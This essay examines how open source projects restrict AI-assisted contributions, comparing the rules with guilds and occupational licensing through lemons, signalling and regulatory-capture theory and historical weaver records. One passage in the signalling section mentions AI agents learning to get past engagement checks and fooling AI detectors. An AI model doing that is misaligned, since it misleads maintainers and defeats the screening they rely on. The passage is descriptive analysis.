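# Gatekeeping AI-assisted work: what guilds, occupational licensing and open source show about quality and rents

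## Why AI-assisted work has led communities to restrict who may contribute

Ghostty is a free terminal program, a window where programmers type commands. Anyone may read, copy and alter its source code, but the project automatically closes a change proposed for the official version unless a maintainer (a person with authority to accept or refuse changes) has vouched for the sender. The maintainers' reason is that AI has made it trivial to generate contributions that look plausible but are poor.

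Does such a rule protect the quality of the program or the people who already contribute to it? The same question arises wherever people offer AI-assisted work, meaning work produced partly or wholly with generative AI, whether or not a person has checked it. A gate is any rule that decides who may contribute or sell work, as distinct from a judgment on one piece of work. Economists call the income or advantage that insiders gain because a gate keeps others out, beyond what competition would give them, a rent. A gate can both raise quality and produce rents, which is why historians still argue about the medieval and early modern guilds.

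### How an open source project takes in work

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anybody inspect, change and redistribute the code. The code sits in a repository, which stores every version, and many projects host theirs on the website GitHub. An outsider who wants to change the program copies, or "forks", the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, proposing that the maintainers add the edit to the original. A maintainer reviews the change, may comment or ask for revisions, and then either merges it into the program or closes the request.

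An open source licence lets people copy and edit the code, but as Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, it gives nobody a right to take part in a project, submit changes to it or have anyone review them. Maintainers can therefore refuse every outside change without breaching the licence, and anyone they refuse can keep the copy and may publish it as a separate version, or fork. The makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, have their own fork of the programming language Zig, whose maintainers accept no AI-written changes. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, Hashimoto (2026) describes a public quarrel over that ban in which the fork came up. Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of Ghostty, uses AI heavily but still gives money to Zig.

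Reviewing contributions also trains future maintainers. A user might begin by reporting a fault and later send a small fix. The comments on that fix teach the newcomer how the program is built and what standards contributions must meet, and the maintainers see how the newcomer takes criticism. After enough good changes, they may let the newcomer merge other people's work. A rule that turns away first attempts therefore also affects who will maintain the program in later years.

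### Cheap to produce, slow to judge

For a long time, the work of writing a change limited the number of submissions. Before pull requests, contributors used mailing lists, where they had to subscribe, learn the customs, format a change correctly and explain why it mattered. That effort did not guarantee quality, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, but it meant most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project. It also excluded people, and many projects worked hard to lower the barrier.

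In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) treat review as an investment under uncertainty, because maintainers have few hours and must commit some of them to a submission before knowing how good it is. The effort behind a patch used to help maintainers judge its quality. It also helped them judge newcomers, since someone who had worked hard on a weak patch might be worth teaching. Generative AI makes both judgments harder, because a contributor can now obtain a tidy patch in seconds, along with the description, the tests and even the replies to the reviewer's questions. The contributor is then better placed than the maintainer to know the quality of the work, which economists call an information asymmetry.

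The time a maintainer needs to evaluate a submission has not fallen to match. The maintainer still has to work out what the change is for, whether it is correct and whether it suits the rest of the program, then look after it once the contributor has gone. Reviewing a pull request takes a human about as long as it ever did, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, while the number that developers merge across the site rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million by mid-2026. These figures count accepted changes from both insiders and outsiders, so they are evidence of much more code but give little indication of how much of the submitted work is bad.

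A higher volume of submissions can harm a project even when every contributor acts in good faith. Suppose a maintainer can review ten changes a week and ten arrive, five of them good. The project gains five good changes. Now suppose changes become easier to produce and forty arrive each week, eight of them good. There are more good changes than before, but a maintainer who picks ten at random will find only two on average. Any method of choosing better than at random recovers part of the loss, and restricting who may contribute is one crude method.

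The gap is widest where submissions can't be tested automatically. Robles and German found several projects, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, that accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it but forbid AI-written descriptions of bugs. Tests can separate much working code from broken code, but somebody has to spend time trying to reproduce a bug to find out whether the report is genuine. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying cash rewards for security reports after AI-generated reports multiplied, each taking hours to check.

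AI-assisted work is not inherently bad. "AI slop", the usual name for low-quality AI-generated submissions in volume, describes one use of the tools, and a careful contributor may send excellent work made with the same model. The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks, most of them in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment.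 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Deciding whether a change belongs in a particular program often requires similar judgment.

Better models do not obviously weaken the case for restricting contributions, because maintainers can use them too. A maintainer who knows the program can often direct an AI agent to write a change with less effort than it takes to review a stranger's version. Robles and German argue that some projects now refuse all outside code, including code that people wrote by hand, because contributions no longer justify the effort of reviewing them. That motive does not fit either half of the question about Ghostty very neatly. The refused work may be good, and the maintainers may gain only time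 by refusing it, but outsiders still lose a way to join the project.

AI could also reduce the work of reviewing contributions, and researchers are building agents for that purpose. If those agents came to judge fit and correctness reliably, review time would be less scarce and the case for restricting contributors would be much weaker, though someone would still have to answer for what the project accepts.

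### The range of gates

Projects have responded with rules that vary widely in severity. The table lists them roughly from mild to strict, with bans on AI at the end because they are hard to rank. A ban shuts out contributors who depend on the tools but doesn't affect those who write everything by hand.

| Gate | What an outsider must do | What the rule looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say which AI tool helped, and how much | The tool |
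| Human accountability | Understand the change and answer for it | The work |
| Cap | Keep only a set number of pull requests open at once | The person |
| Prior approval | Get the problem or the plan accepted before submitting | The work |
| Vouching | Find an insider who will vouch | The person |
| Invitation only | Wait for the project to ask | The person |
| Full closure | Report problems and leave the code to insiders | The person |
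| Ban on AI | Write the change without generative AI | The tool |

A gate on the work sets conditions that anybody can meet. Contributors to webpack, which bundles code for websites, may use any tool, but the project's *AI Usage Policy* requires them to review a model's output before asking others to, and holds them fully accountable for it. ESLint, a program that checks code for errors, limits contributions to problems that its maintainers have already accepted as worth solving. Such rules let strangers contribute, so they save less time than rules about who may contribute. Somebody still has to discuss the plan and find out whether the contributor understands the change, which is harder when a model can draft the contributor's answers.

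Rules on AI use depend on contributors' honesty, since a maintainer cannot reliably tell from the code whether its author used AI. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* asks contributors to name the tool and say how much they used it. Zig's maintainers refuse AI-assisted work altogether, mainly because they review a newcomer's first patches in the hope of gaining a trustworthy colleague, and they believe that reviewing a model's output does not help with that. A ban is a crude filter for quality, because it turns away good AI-assisted work and lets poor handwritten work through to review. Some projects, however, ban AI over copyright or on ethical grounds, and evidence that the code is good would not address those objections.

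Restricting who may contribute saves the most review time, because a maintainer can refuse a submission without opening it. The restriction can be as mild as a cap on how many pull requests each person may have open, which GitHub now lets projects set for people without write access, with exemptions for trusted contributors. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) explained to colleagues that the mapping project GRASS chose a limit of 20 so that no single user could overwhelm it. OpenAI is stricter and takes outside code for Codex, its coding agent, by invitation only. The web browser project Ladybird has stopped accepting public pull requests but still welcomes bug reports and testing. GitHub also has settings that reserve pull requests for collaborators or turn them off entirely.

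Robles and German quote Ghostty among the projects that prohibit AI, yet its contributor guide says that using AI to write code is fine as long as the contributor understands the result. Ghostty's vouching rule instead restricts who may contribute, so an approved contributor may send AI-assisted code that the project would close unread if a stranger sent it. This kind of restriction gives the strongest grounds for suspecting rents, because insiders choose who joins them and need not base that choice on the merits of any particular change.

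### Guilds, licences and certificates

A guild was an association of people in one trade, usually with a legal right to keep non-members from practicing that trade in a given place. In many European towns, a would-be shoemaker served a master as an apprentice, worked for wages as a journeyman, and then had to satisfy the guild, often with a test piece and a fee, before opening a shop. The masters who admitted newcomers could judge work better than most customers, but they also gained a competitor with each person they admitted.

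An occupational licence is government permission that a person must have to practise an occupation legally. Doctors and lawyers commonly need one, and American states also require hairdressers to have one. The government sets the conditions, typically training and an examination, though members of the occupation often sit on the boards that apply them.

Certification is milder because uncertified people may still work. It marks tested competence or origin, and customers may use or ignore it. A garage can advertise that its mechanics have passed an industry examination, and drivers who do not care about this can go elsewhere. In open source, a programmer's public record of merged changes serves a similar purpose, since maintainers may consult or ignore it.

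These institutions are fair comparisons because they address the same problem. Someone has to rely on work whose quality is hard to judge beforehand, and an insider offers to screen the people who supply it. These institutions also have long histories, with changes in the law that let researchers compare places with and without entry restrictions. AI-assisted contributions don't have a comparably long history.

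Open source restrictions differ from guilds and occupational licences mainly in legal reach. A guild or licence binds a whole market, so a person without admission may not lawfully serve even a customer who is willing to take the risk. Maintainers control only their own repository, and a programmer whom Ghostty turns away may fork the program, offer the fork to anyone, or work on another project. Maintainers are also more like customers refusing a delivery they would have to deal with than guild masters keeping out rival sellers. They become more like guild masters once they and their agents write all the code themselves, because they then do the work that outsiders used to supply.

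Control of one repository can still be valuable. A fork starts without the original's name, users or maintainers, and people contribute to well-known projects partly to gain visibility and help their careers. Some projects also pay. Ghostty spends almost all its donations on paying contributors, according to its *1.4.0* release notes (2026). A refusal can also extend beyond one project. Ghostty publishes a list of people it has denounced for repeatedly breaking its rules or sending poor work, so that other projects can block them automatically. If many projects adopted such a list, its reach would be closer to a guild's, even though no law would enforce it.

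## The economic theory of entry restrictions

Economists explain entry restrictions in two ways. In one account, buyers cannot tell good work from bad, so good suppliers leave the market unless a restriction keeps out enough bad work. In the other, suppliers want fewer competitors and use quality as an excuse. The accounts have different implications for how strict a restriction becomes and what happens to it when circumstances change, so evidence can help to distinguish between them.

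### When buyers cannot tell good work from bad

The quality argument for restricting entry starts with Akerlof's (1970) analysis of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. An owner learns a car's faults by driving it, but a buyer cannot see them, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Akerlof showed how this can destroy the market.

In his numerical example, put in dollars, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally common. Buyers value any car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of $2,000 all the owners would sell, but the average car is worth only $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, and the average car still on offer is worth $1,125 to a buyer. At every lower price, the average car on offer is also worth less to a buyer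 than the price, so no cars sell.

A maintainer with a queue of pull requests has a similar problem but can't protect themselves by paying less, as car buyers can, because a pull request has no price. The maintainer has to do all the work of reviewing each one, whether it is good or bad. Bad submissions may still drive out good ones if careful contributors tire of waiting in the same queue as careless ones, but someone who needs the fix will probably wait.

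Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate, and licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers reduce the uncertainty itself. Personal knowledge also helps. Village moneylenders in India could lend to people whose character they knew, while a middleman who tried to compete with them was apt to attract the bad risks and lose money. Vouching relies on the same kind of knowledge. But Akerlof also noted that when few firms have a reputation for honest dealing, those firms can earn a monopoly rent from it, and he warned that power can become concentrated in these institutions.

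### How high to set a minimum standard

A small addition to Akerlof's example shows how a gate can make trade possible. Suppose the law bans the sale of any car that its owner values below about $667. The remaining cars are worth an average of $1,333 to their owners and $2,000 to buyers. At a price of $2,000, all their owners are willing to sell, so two thirds of all cars are sold, compared with none before the ban.

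If the standard rises to $1,000, the average car on sale is worth $2,250 to a buyer. If buyers bid the price up that far, every remaining seller gains $250 and would vote for the stricter rule. But a sixth of all the cars have dropped out of the market, although buyers valued each of them more than its owner did, and the total gain from trade falls by about 16 per cent.

Hayne Leland reached similar conclusions from a more general model in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979). He found that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases, but that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. In his model, the price buyers will pay depends on average quality and the quantity for sale. A stricter standard raises average quality and reduces supply, and both push up the price. The profession profits from both effects, but customers benefit only from the higher quality.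 According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which works through the algebra, a standard does the most good when buyers are sensitive to quality, higher prices do little to reduce demand, and good quality costs little extra to provide.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that badly informed buyers generally produce a lemons market but denied that this alone justifies a licence. Leland had assumed that better suppliers have better opportunities elsewhere, and so leave first when prices fall. When Metzger assumed instead that opportunity costs fall as quality rises, licensing was no longer certain to help. Open source may sometimes be closer to Metzger's case, since many skilled programmers contribute to tools they use every day and would not leave so readily.

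*Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* argues that a minimum standard leaves customers worse off. Customers who know that some practitioners are charlatans pay less, which already compensates them for the risk. A minimum standard removes both the charlatans and the discount, and because it also reduces competition, prices rise by more than the improvement is worth. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), in an account of the same research, adds that even informing customers about practitioners' quality can hurt them. The argument is serious for paid professions but much weaker for pull requests, because maintainers don't pay for them and so have no discount to lose.

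### Licensing as required training

Most licences test a person's training but do not check their later work. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) analyses licensing as a training requirement of this kind. Moral hazard here means a professional's temptation to cut corners where the client cannot see. Required training reduces this temptation because skilled people find careful work easier.

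In Shapiro's model, licensing tends to benefit customers who care a great deal about quality, at the expense of those who would have settled for something cheaper. A client with a complicated estate may be glad that every lawyer has trained for a long time, but a client whose will fits on one page pays for training the job did not require. Licensing may still raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers if customers cannot observe how much training a seller has. If they can, it makes some people worse off and nobody better off, since customers could have chosen for themselves.

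Shapiro found that certification can also be wasteful, because professionals may take more training than their work needs in order to attract customers with a more impressive certificate. The waste can be large enough to make certification worse than either licensing or no regulation.

AI weakens the connection between a professional's training and the work the client receives. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that the law still requires a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, but has no terms for what the credential certifies when a model produced the substance of the work. It suggests, among other things, a credential that makes holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign. In Akerlof's terms, this is closer to a guarantee than to a licence, and it would work only if the signer could pay for the damage.

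### Effort as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained when effort can indicate ability, as the effort behind a patch once did for maintainers. A signal distinguishes able people from less able ones only if it is easier for able people to produce.

In Spence's example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and abler workers are worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each has. Education does not make anyone more productive, and each unit costs a weaker worker 1 and an abler worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he earns without studying. An abler worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the abler workers therefore study, which confirms the employer's belief that education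 indicates ability.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education sorts the workers equally well, so raising it within that range only adds to the abler workers' costs. Those workers may not benefit from signalling at all. If the two groups are the same size, an employer who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than the abler workers keep after paying for their education. A demanding entry requirement can therefore be wasteful even if it sorts workers perfectly.

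If AI cut everyone's costs in this example to a tenth, a requirement could still separate abler workers from weaker ones, but it would have to rise to between 10 and 20 units. If AI instead made both groups' costs equal, no requirement could separate them, because weaker workers would find it worthwhile to meet any requirement that abler workers would.

In recent models of signalling, AI assistance inflates standards. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Employers can still identify able workers, but purchases by weaker workers raise the amount that the most able must produce. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than before. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a second kind of evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. The most able workers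 prefer to rely on the trial, and add more written output only if the trial is too short to deter weaker workers from imitating them.

Demanding more output is a poor remedy for maintainers because somebody has to review it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this problem for scientific journals. An editor can discourage weak researchers from imitating strong ones by requiring broader projects, but as research becomes easier to produce, the necessary breadth eventually takes more reviewing time than any fixed amount available. The average quality of the work under review then falls. Reviewers volunteer partly to help establish something valuable, so they offer less time. In the model, easier production doesn't cause this harm if the editor can observe quality directly. Achim therefore proposes better checking tools, more informative first screening, and submission fees.

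Some evidence suggests that written signals have already lost value. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market with no written signals, in which employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation describes an extreme case, but in the estimates behind it, workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation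 on the site, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in estimated ability, which matters for gates that assess the person.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) suggests asking contributors for small signs of real engagement before a maintainer starts a review. As Spence's condition requires, genuine newcomers should find these easier to give than people who send many submissions to projects they barely know. This difference may not last. The paper expects AI agents to learn to get past such checks, and warns that AI tools for detecting engagement could be fooled with as little effort as it took to produce the submissions.

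### The case that gates serve insiders

Adam Smith doubted the quality argument. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that guilds restricted entry to keep up their members' earnings, that long apprenticeships did not prevent bad workmanship, and that fear of losing customers disciplined a craftsman better than his guild did.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman applied the argument to occupational licences. He observed that the pressure for a licence usually comes from people in the occupation, not from their customers. Where customers lack information, he preferred certification to licensing because it informs them without limiting their choice. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie raises a related objection to guilds, arguing that customers needed information about quality rather than one fixed standard. Friedman accepted that certification does not protect third parties,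 for instance when an incompetent doctor lets an epidemic spread. Software has third parties too, since a program's users rarely choose whose code goes into it. This is a reason to check code before merging it, but it does not by itself show that a project should restrict who may submit it.

To explain why governments agree to restrict entry, George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. As ProMarket (2021) explains, the reasoning depends on how easily each side can organise. A restriction on entry may be worth thousands of dollars a year to each practitioner while costing each customer a few cents, so practitioners have good reason to hire lobbyists and customers may never notice. Rules other than licensing can also restrict entry. *Economics of Occupational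 Licensing* gives the example of hygiene rules that make restaurants buy special dishwashing equipment, which can deter people from opening one.

Open source maintainers write their own rules, so they don't need to lobby anyone, but Stigler's point about organisation still applies to them. They talk to one another constantly, while the people a rule discourages are strangers who may never find out how many others it discouraged.

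### A worked example of review

Suppose each good submission from an outsider saves the maintainers v = 6 hours of their own work, a bad one saves nothing, and each review takes them c = 1 hour. Reviewing submissions then saves the maintainers time on average if the share of good ones exceeds c/v, or one in six.

| Situation | Reviewed | Good among them | Hours saved | Hours spent | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
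| Before AI, no gate | 100 | 40 | 240 | 100 | +140 |
| After AI, no gate | 300 | 45 | 270 | 300 | −30 |
| After AI, vouching | 50 | 30 | 180 | 50 | +130 |
| After AI, automatic check | 72 | 42 | 252 | 102 | +150 |

In this example, AI brings in five more good submissions, but the share of good ones falls from 40 to 15 per cent, and the project loses 30 hours on balance if it reviews everything. It would do better to accept no submissions and break even. Vouching raises the share to 60 per cent and restores most of the original benefit, but leaves 15 good submissions unreviewed.

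The automatic check takes 0.1 hours for each of the 300 submissions, including any human attention it needs. It passes 42 of the 45 good submissions and 30 of the 255 bad ones. It beats vouching by 20 hours and does not depend on who the contributor is. That advantage would disappear if the check passed 50 bad submissions instead of 30, which is a risk because contributors can use AI to revise their work until it passes.

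Some kinds of poor work are also hard to catch automatically. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, distinguish technical validation, which AI increasingly handles, from judging whether work is original and significant. Papers that are correct but not worth publishing pass technical validation and take up the time of the people who judge originality and significance. A pull request that works but adds something the program does not need would take up a maintainer's time in the same way.

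Another possibility is to make contributors bear part of the cost. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged a submission fee in July 2026, including 68 per cent of the top 50 and 2 per cent of the bottom 50. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares fees with a limit on submissions per author. A fee set to produce the same amount of reviewing as a limit can price some authors out. A limit makes authors choose their best work, but it is hard on someone with an unusual number of good papers. A cap on open pull requests, like the one at GRASS, has the same advantage and drawback.

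The result changes completely if the maintainers have good AI agents of their own. Suppose these agents can do the work of a typical good submission so easily that v falls from 6 hours to 0.8. A review still takes an hour, so c/v is now 1.25, and the share of good submissions can never exceed that. Even if every outsider sent perfect code, the maintainers would lose 0.2 hours on each review. Some projects whose maintainers code with agents have closed to outside submissions for roughly this reason. Neither vouching nor an automatic check can reverse the result, because reviewing even good submissions now loses time.

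The sum counts only hours that maintainers save or spend. It leaves out the training of successors, and even a small allowance for that could matter a lot. In the last case, where every submission is good, a review would be worthwhile if it produced future help worth more than 12 minutes. The sum also leaves out what users need but maintainers do not. Robles and German argue that an outsider could once make a neglected feature more likely by writing it, but under a closed gate can only ask for it. Such a feature adds nothing to v, however many people want it, because the maintainers were never going to build it and so it saves them no time.

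### Five tests for telling quality from rents

Maintainers who stop reading bad submissions save review time, which is not a rent under the definition used here. They gain a rent only if keeping others out also brings them income, influence or recognition that they would otherwise have had to compete for. Five questions based on the theory help to distinguish saved time from rents.

1. Does the gate judge the work or the person? A gate on the person turns away some good work, like the 15 submissions in the example. Judging people may still be the cheapest way to protect quality, as it was for the moneylenders. It does require evidence that insiders can recognise good contributors. Rules about the work can also keep people out, if they are as expensive to meet as the dishwashing rule.

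2. Does quality rise for users, compared with similar places that have no gate? The average quality of accepted work is a poor measure, since it can rise simply because less gets through. Bichler and Gopal advise journals to watch how much poor work they endorse and how many people take part. In a paid occupation, higher prices do not settle the matter either. The model of Kleiner and Soltas (2022) allows licensing to restrict the supply of workers and also to make customers willing to pay more for better ones.

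3. Do insiders gain, and do they obey the same rule? If the aim is quality, a careless insider is as much of a problem as a careless outsider. According to Econlib, licensing agencies are usually keener to prosecute people without a licence than to discipline those who have one, which is what the rent account predicts. An exemption for insiders is not always suspicious, because a long record of good work is real information. It becomes harder to defend when insiders keep the exemption after repeated failures.

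4. Does the gate loosen when the problem eases or a cheaper check appears? In the example, a project that could use the automatic check would have no quality reason to keep vouching instead. Stigler's theory implies that insiders will defend the restriction anyway. Slow change is weaker evidence than open resistance, since volunteers often leave rules alone simply because they are busy.

5. Can the people whom the gate excludes go elsewhere? A gate produces little rent if customers can easily hire outsiders or if contributors can do equally useful work on another project. Certification passes this test, licensing fails it, and open source, where anyone may fork, lies in between. A way out limits the harm a gate can do, but says little about whether the gate improves quality.

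Answers will often conflict, because the same gate can serve both purposes. Like the guild masters, insiders are often both the best judges of newcomers and their future competitors. In the car example, the first $667 of the standard created a market and the next $333 mainly enriched the remaining sellers, though both steps raised the average quality of the cars on sale. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a similar view from the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that some regulations improve health or safety on balance but still weaken competition. For example, large established firms can bear the burden of proving a new drug safe and effective much more easily than small ones can.

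Insiders may be sincere when they introduce a restriction. A maintainer may limit contributions purely to protect the program, then find it comfortable to have fewer arguments about the program's direction and more of the credit going to insiders. What people said when they introduced a restriction is therefore weaker evidence than what they did with it later, especially if the original problem went away.

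## What guild records show about quality, training and innovation

Guild charters preserve many of the reasons masters gave when they asked a ruler for the right to keep others out of their trade. Some guilds left accounts of the fines they collected, and town courts kept minutes of disputes over cloth and apprentices. Historians can therefore compare what masters promised with some of what they did, but still disagree about whether guilds improved the quality of work.

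S. R. Epstein and Sheilagh Ogilvie debated guilds in the *Economic History Review* in 2008. In *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, Epstein (2008) defended guilds and wrote that Ogilvie, a critic of guilds, had wrongly presented one German industry as typical of Europe. He died before he could answer her reply, *Rehabilitating the guilds* (Ogilvie, 2008), which said that his claims lacked evidence and that he had misread hers.

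Weavers in the Black Forest region of Württemberg, Germany, made worsted, a light woollen cloth. In *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, Ogilvie (2004) studied the accounts of the weavers' guild at Wildberg, petitions, court minutes and merchants' papers. The guild's accounts survive for 1598 to 1760, except for a gap between 1648 and 1665. From 1650 the weavers had to sell all their cloth to an association of merchants and dyers in the nearby town of Calw, at prices and in quantities that the two sides negotiated.

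### Inspection and reputation

The case for guild inspection starts from the same problem as Akerlof's used-car market, which is that buyers cannot fully judge quality before they buy. A merchant at a fair could measure a cloth but not tell how well it would wear, and he might never meet the weaver again. Richardson (2008) argues in *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* that medieval manufacturers reached distant buyers by giving their goods conspicuous traits that were expensive to counterfeit, such as a particular colour or weave, or the pitch at which pewter rang. If buyers could recognise a town's cloth but not the individual weaver's, a careless weaver could profit from his neighbours' good name while damaging it, so they had a reason to inspect his work.

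*Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* (Ogilvie, 2007) quotes Bo Gustafsson's 1987 argument that craftsmen founded guilds primarily to guarantee a minimum quality, and that most guild statutes dealt with this. By Ogilvie's account, Epstein added that a minimum standard makes quality more predictable, and that the many fines for bad work prove guilds took the matter seriously.

The Wildberg accounts give this view some support. More than half of the fines that Ogilvie could classify were for breaking the quality rules.

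| Offence | Number of fines, 1598–1760 | Average fine in Gulden, 1598–1647 | Average fine in Gulden, 1700–1760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of cloth | 357 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Guild honour and solidarity | 93 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Production monopoly | 84 | 1.08 | 0.47 |
| Sealing of cloth | 69 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Control of labour | 20 | 1.00 | no fines |
| Limits on quantity | 9 | no fines | 0.94 |
| All offences | 632 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

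Ogilvie draws the opposite conclusion from the same accounts. Over the whole period, the average fine was 0.36 Gulden for a quality offence and 0.59 for all other offences. The usual fine in the charters was about two days' earnings for a weaver. In her view, quality offences were frequent because the fines were too small to deter anyone. She does not accept the charters as proof of concern for quality either. The share of articles that referred to quality was 19 per cent in the first charter, from 1589, 35 per cent in 1611 and 12 per cent in 1686. Guild delegations often drafted the charters themselves, and a promise of good workmanship was hard for an official to oppose.

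The argument from small fines is weaker than the overall averages suggest, because the gap between the average fine for quality offences and the average for all offences comes from the earlier records. Between 1700 and 1760 the two averages were the same. Weavers also could not legally sell cloth that the inspectors refused to seal, so a fine was not the whole penalty.

The total of 357 fines is not obviously large, either. The surviving accounts cover about 145 years, so the guild fined someone over quality two or three times a year on average, in a district with roughly 150 to 250 masters. Perhaps the weaving was good, or the inspectors missed or excused most of the faults. The accounts record no quality fines for 1598–1609, then 62 in the following decade. A new government ordinance of 1611 is a likelier explanation for the increase than a sudden decline in the weaving. The number of fines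 therefore reflects how strictly the guild enforced its rules as well as how badly people wove. Nigel Goose, a historian whom Ogilvie quotes on similar records from London, thought repeated fines firmly indicate an intention to control quality but could also reflect a continuing failure to do so.

Testimony about the inspectors is stronger evidence against the guild. In 1660 one of Wildberg's sealers, who examined finished cloth and attached the guild's seal, asked the town assembly to release him from the job. He said that the sealing went very badly and that anyone who spoke up about it made enemies. He may have exaggerated to get out of the job, but other guilds had the same difficulty. At Gera, in Thuringia, the guild hid the weaver's identity from its inspectors because they would otherwise have been reluctant to reject a relative's or neighbour's work. Wildberg's masters took two-year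 turns as sealer, in order of seniority, so that everyone could enjoy the fees. They therefore had little reason to become good at finding faults.

Merchants in the Black Forest were trying to set up their own inspections by 1642. In 1686 one of them travelled from Calw to Wildberg to measure the guild's sealing counter, which he suspected was too short, and merchants later inspected the seal and the weavers' workshops periodically. The trouble they took to inspect cloth a second time is better evidence that they distrusted the seal than their complaints are. Complaints prove little because buyers have an interest in finding fault with what they buy.

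The guilds' price rules also made the cloth worse, according to Ogilvie. The weavers' guilds capped what a spinner could earn for a pound of yarn. Spinning a fine, even thread took longer but earned no more, so spinners worked as fast as they could and produced coarse, irregular yarn. The guild fined its members for bad work, but its agreement with the Calw merchants had a similar effect on weavers, because the merchants had to take each weaver's quota whatever its quality and could not pay one weaver more than another for better cloth.

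### Jacob Zeyher's cheap cloth

In 1661 a Wildberg weaver named Jacob Zeyher complained that the sealers would not seal his cloth. He made it two ells (an old cloth measure) wide because his customers in Offenburg, in the neighbouring territory of Baden, would not buy it at any other width. The sealers answered that he made "absolutely terrible cloths" and sold them very cheaply, and that this greatly harmed the craft.

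According to Ogilvie, Epstein thought the guild was objecting to illegitimate use of its trade mark, not to shoddy cloth as such. Such misuse would have harmed the reputation that all Wildberg weavers shared. Ogilvie replies that nobody in the record accused Zeyher of misusing the mark. He asked for the seal in the proper way and would also have sold the cloth without it, but the guild allowed neither. She thinks the harm to the weavers was competition from a cheaper producer. In her earlier article, she granted that Zeyher might have been cheating his customers, though they had been buying from him for several years.

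The sealers' complaint fits both readings, and the minutes as Ogilvie quotes them include no testimony from a customer in Offenburg. If she is right that Zeyher could not sell unsealed cloth either, that ban is the best evidence in the case. A guild that cared only about its seal's reputation could have refused to seal the cloth and still let him sell it, which would have made the seal a form of certification. Epstein's side could answer that buyers who recognised Wildberg cloth by its look, as Richardson describes, might have blamed every weaver in the town for Zeyher's work even without a seal.

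The two historians also disagree about minimum standards. Ogilvie thinks customers need information, not a fixed standard. She objects that a minimum removes the cheapest goods, which poorer people may prefer. It also pushes some of the trade into a black market where cheated buyers have no legal remedy, so it does not necessarily make quality more predictable. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), she quotes Simon Clicquot-Blervache, a French industrial inspector who complained in 1758 that French regulations and guilds fixed goods at a single level of quality and made them too expensive to compete, while foreign producers did well selling mediocre and even bad goods at low prices.

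### Hondschoote and the West Riding

Ogilvie compared worsted industries across Europe and found that regions without guild inspection could build successful export trades. Hondschoote, a village in Flanders, was the first great success in the new light cloths of the sixteenth century. Its guild regulations were notoriously weak, with not even minimal quality controls until 1534 and no full ones until the 1570s, after its best years. In her 2014 article, Ogilvie writes that Hondschoote grew without any guild quality regulation up to the mid-sixteenth century, which is slightly too strong for the years after 1534.

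The West Riding of Yorkshire became the most successful worsted region in eighteenth-century Europe by selling "cheap and nasty" cloth. No guild controlled its quality or price, and merchants examined it when they bought it. A committee of manufacturers appointed inspectors, but they were not effective until 1784, long after Yorkshire had come to dominate the world market. Verviers, in what is now Belgium, also had no guilds, but its woollens were second in quality only to England's. The weavers of Maubeuge, in French Flanders, prided themselves on their guild's careful regulation, but by the 1730s they were rapidly losing customers to cheaper rural producers, and by 1750 their industry had died out.

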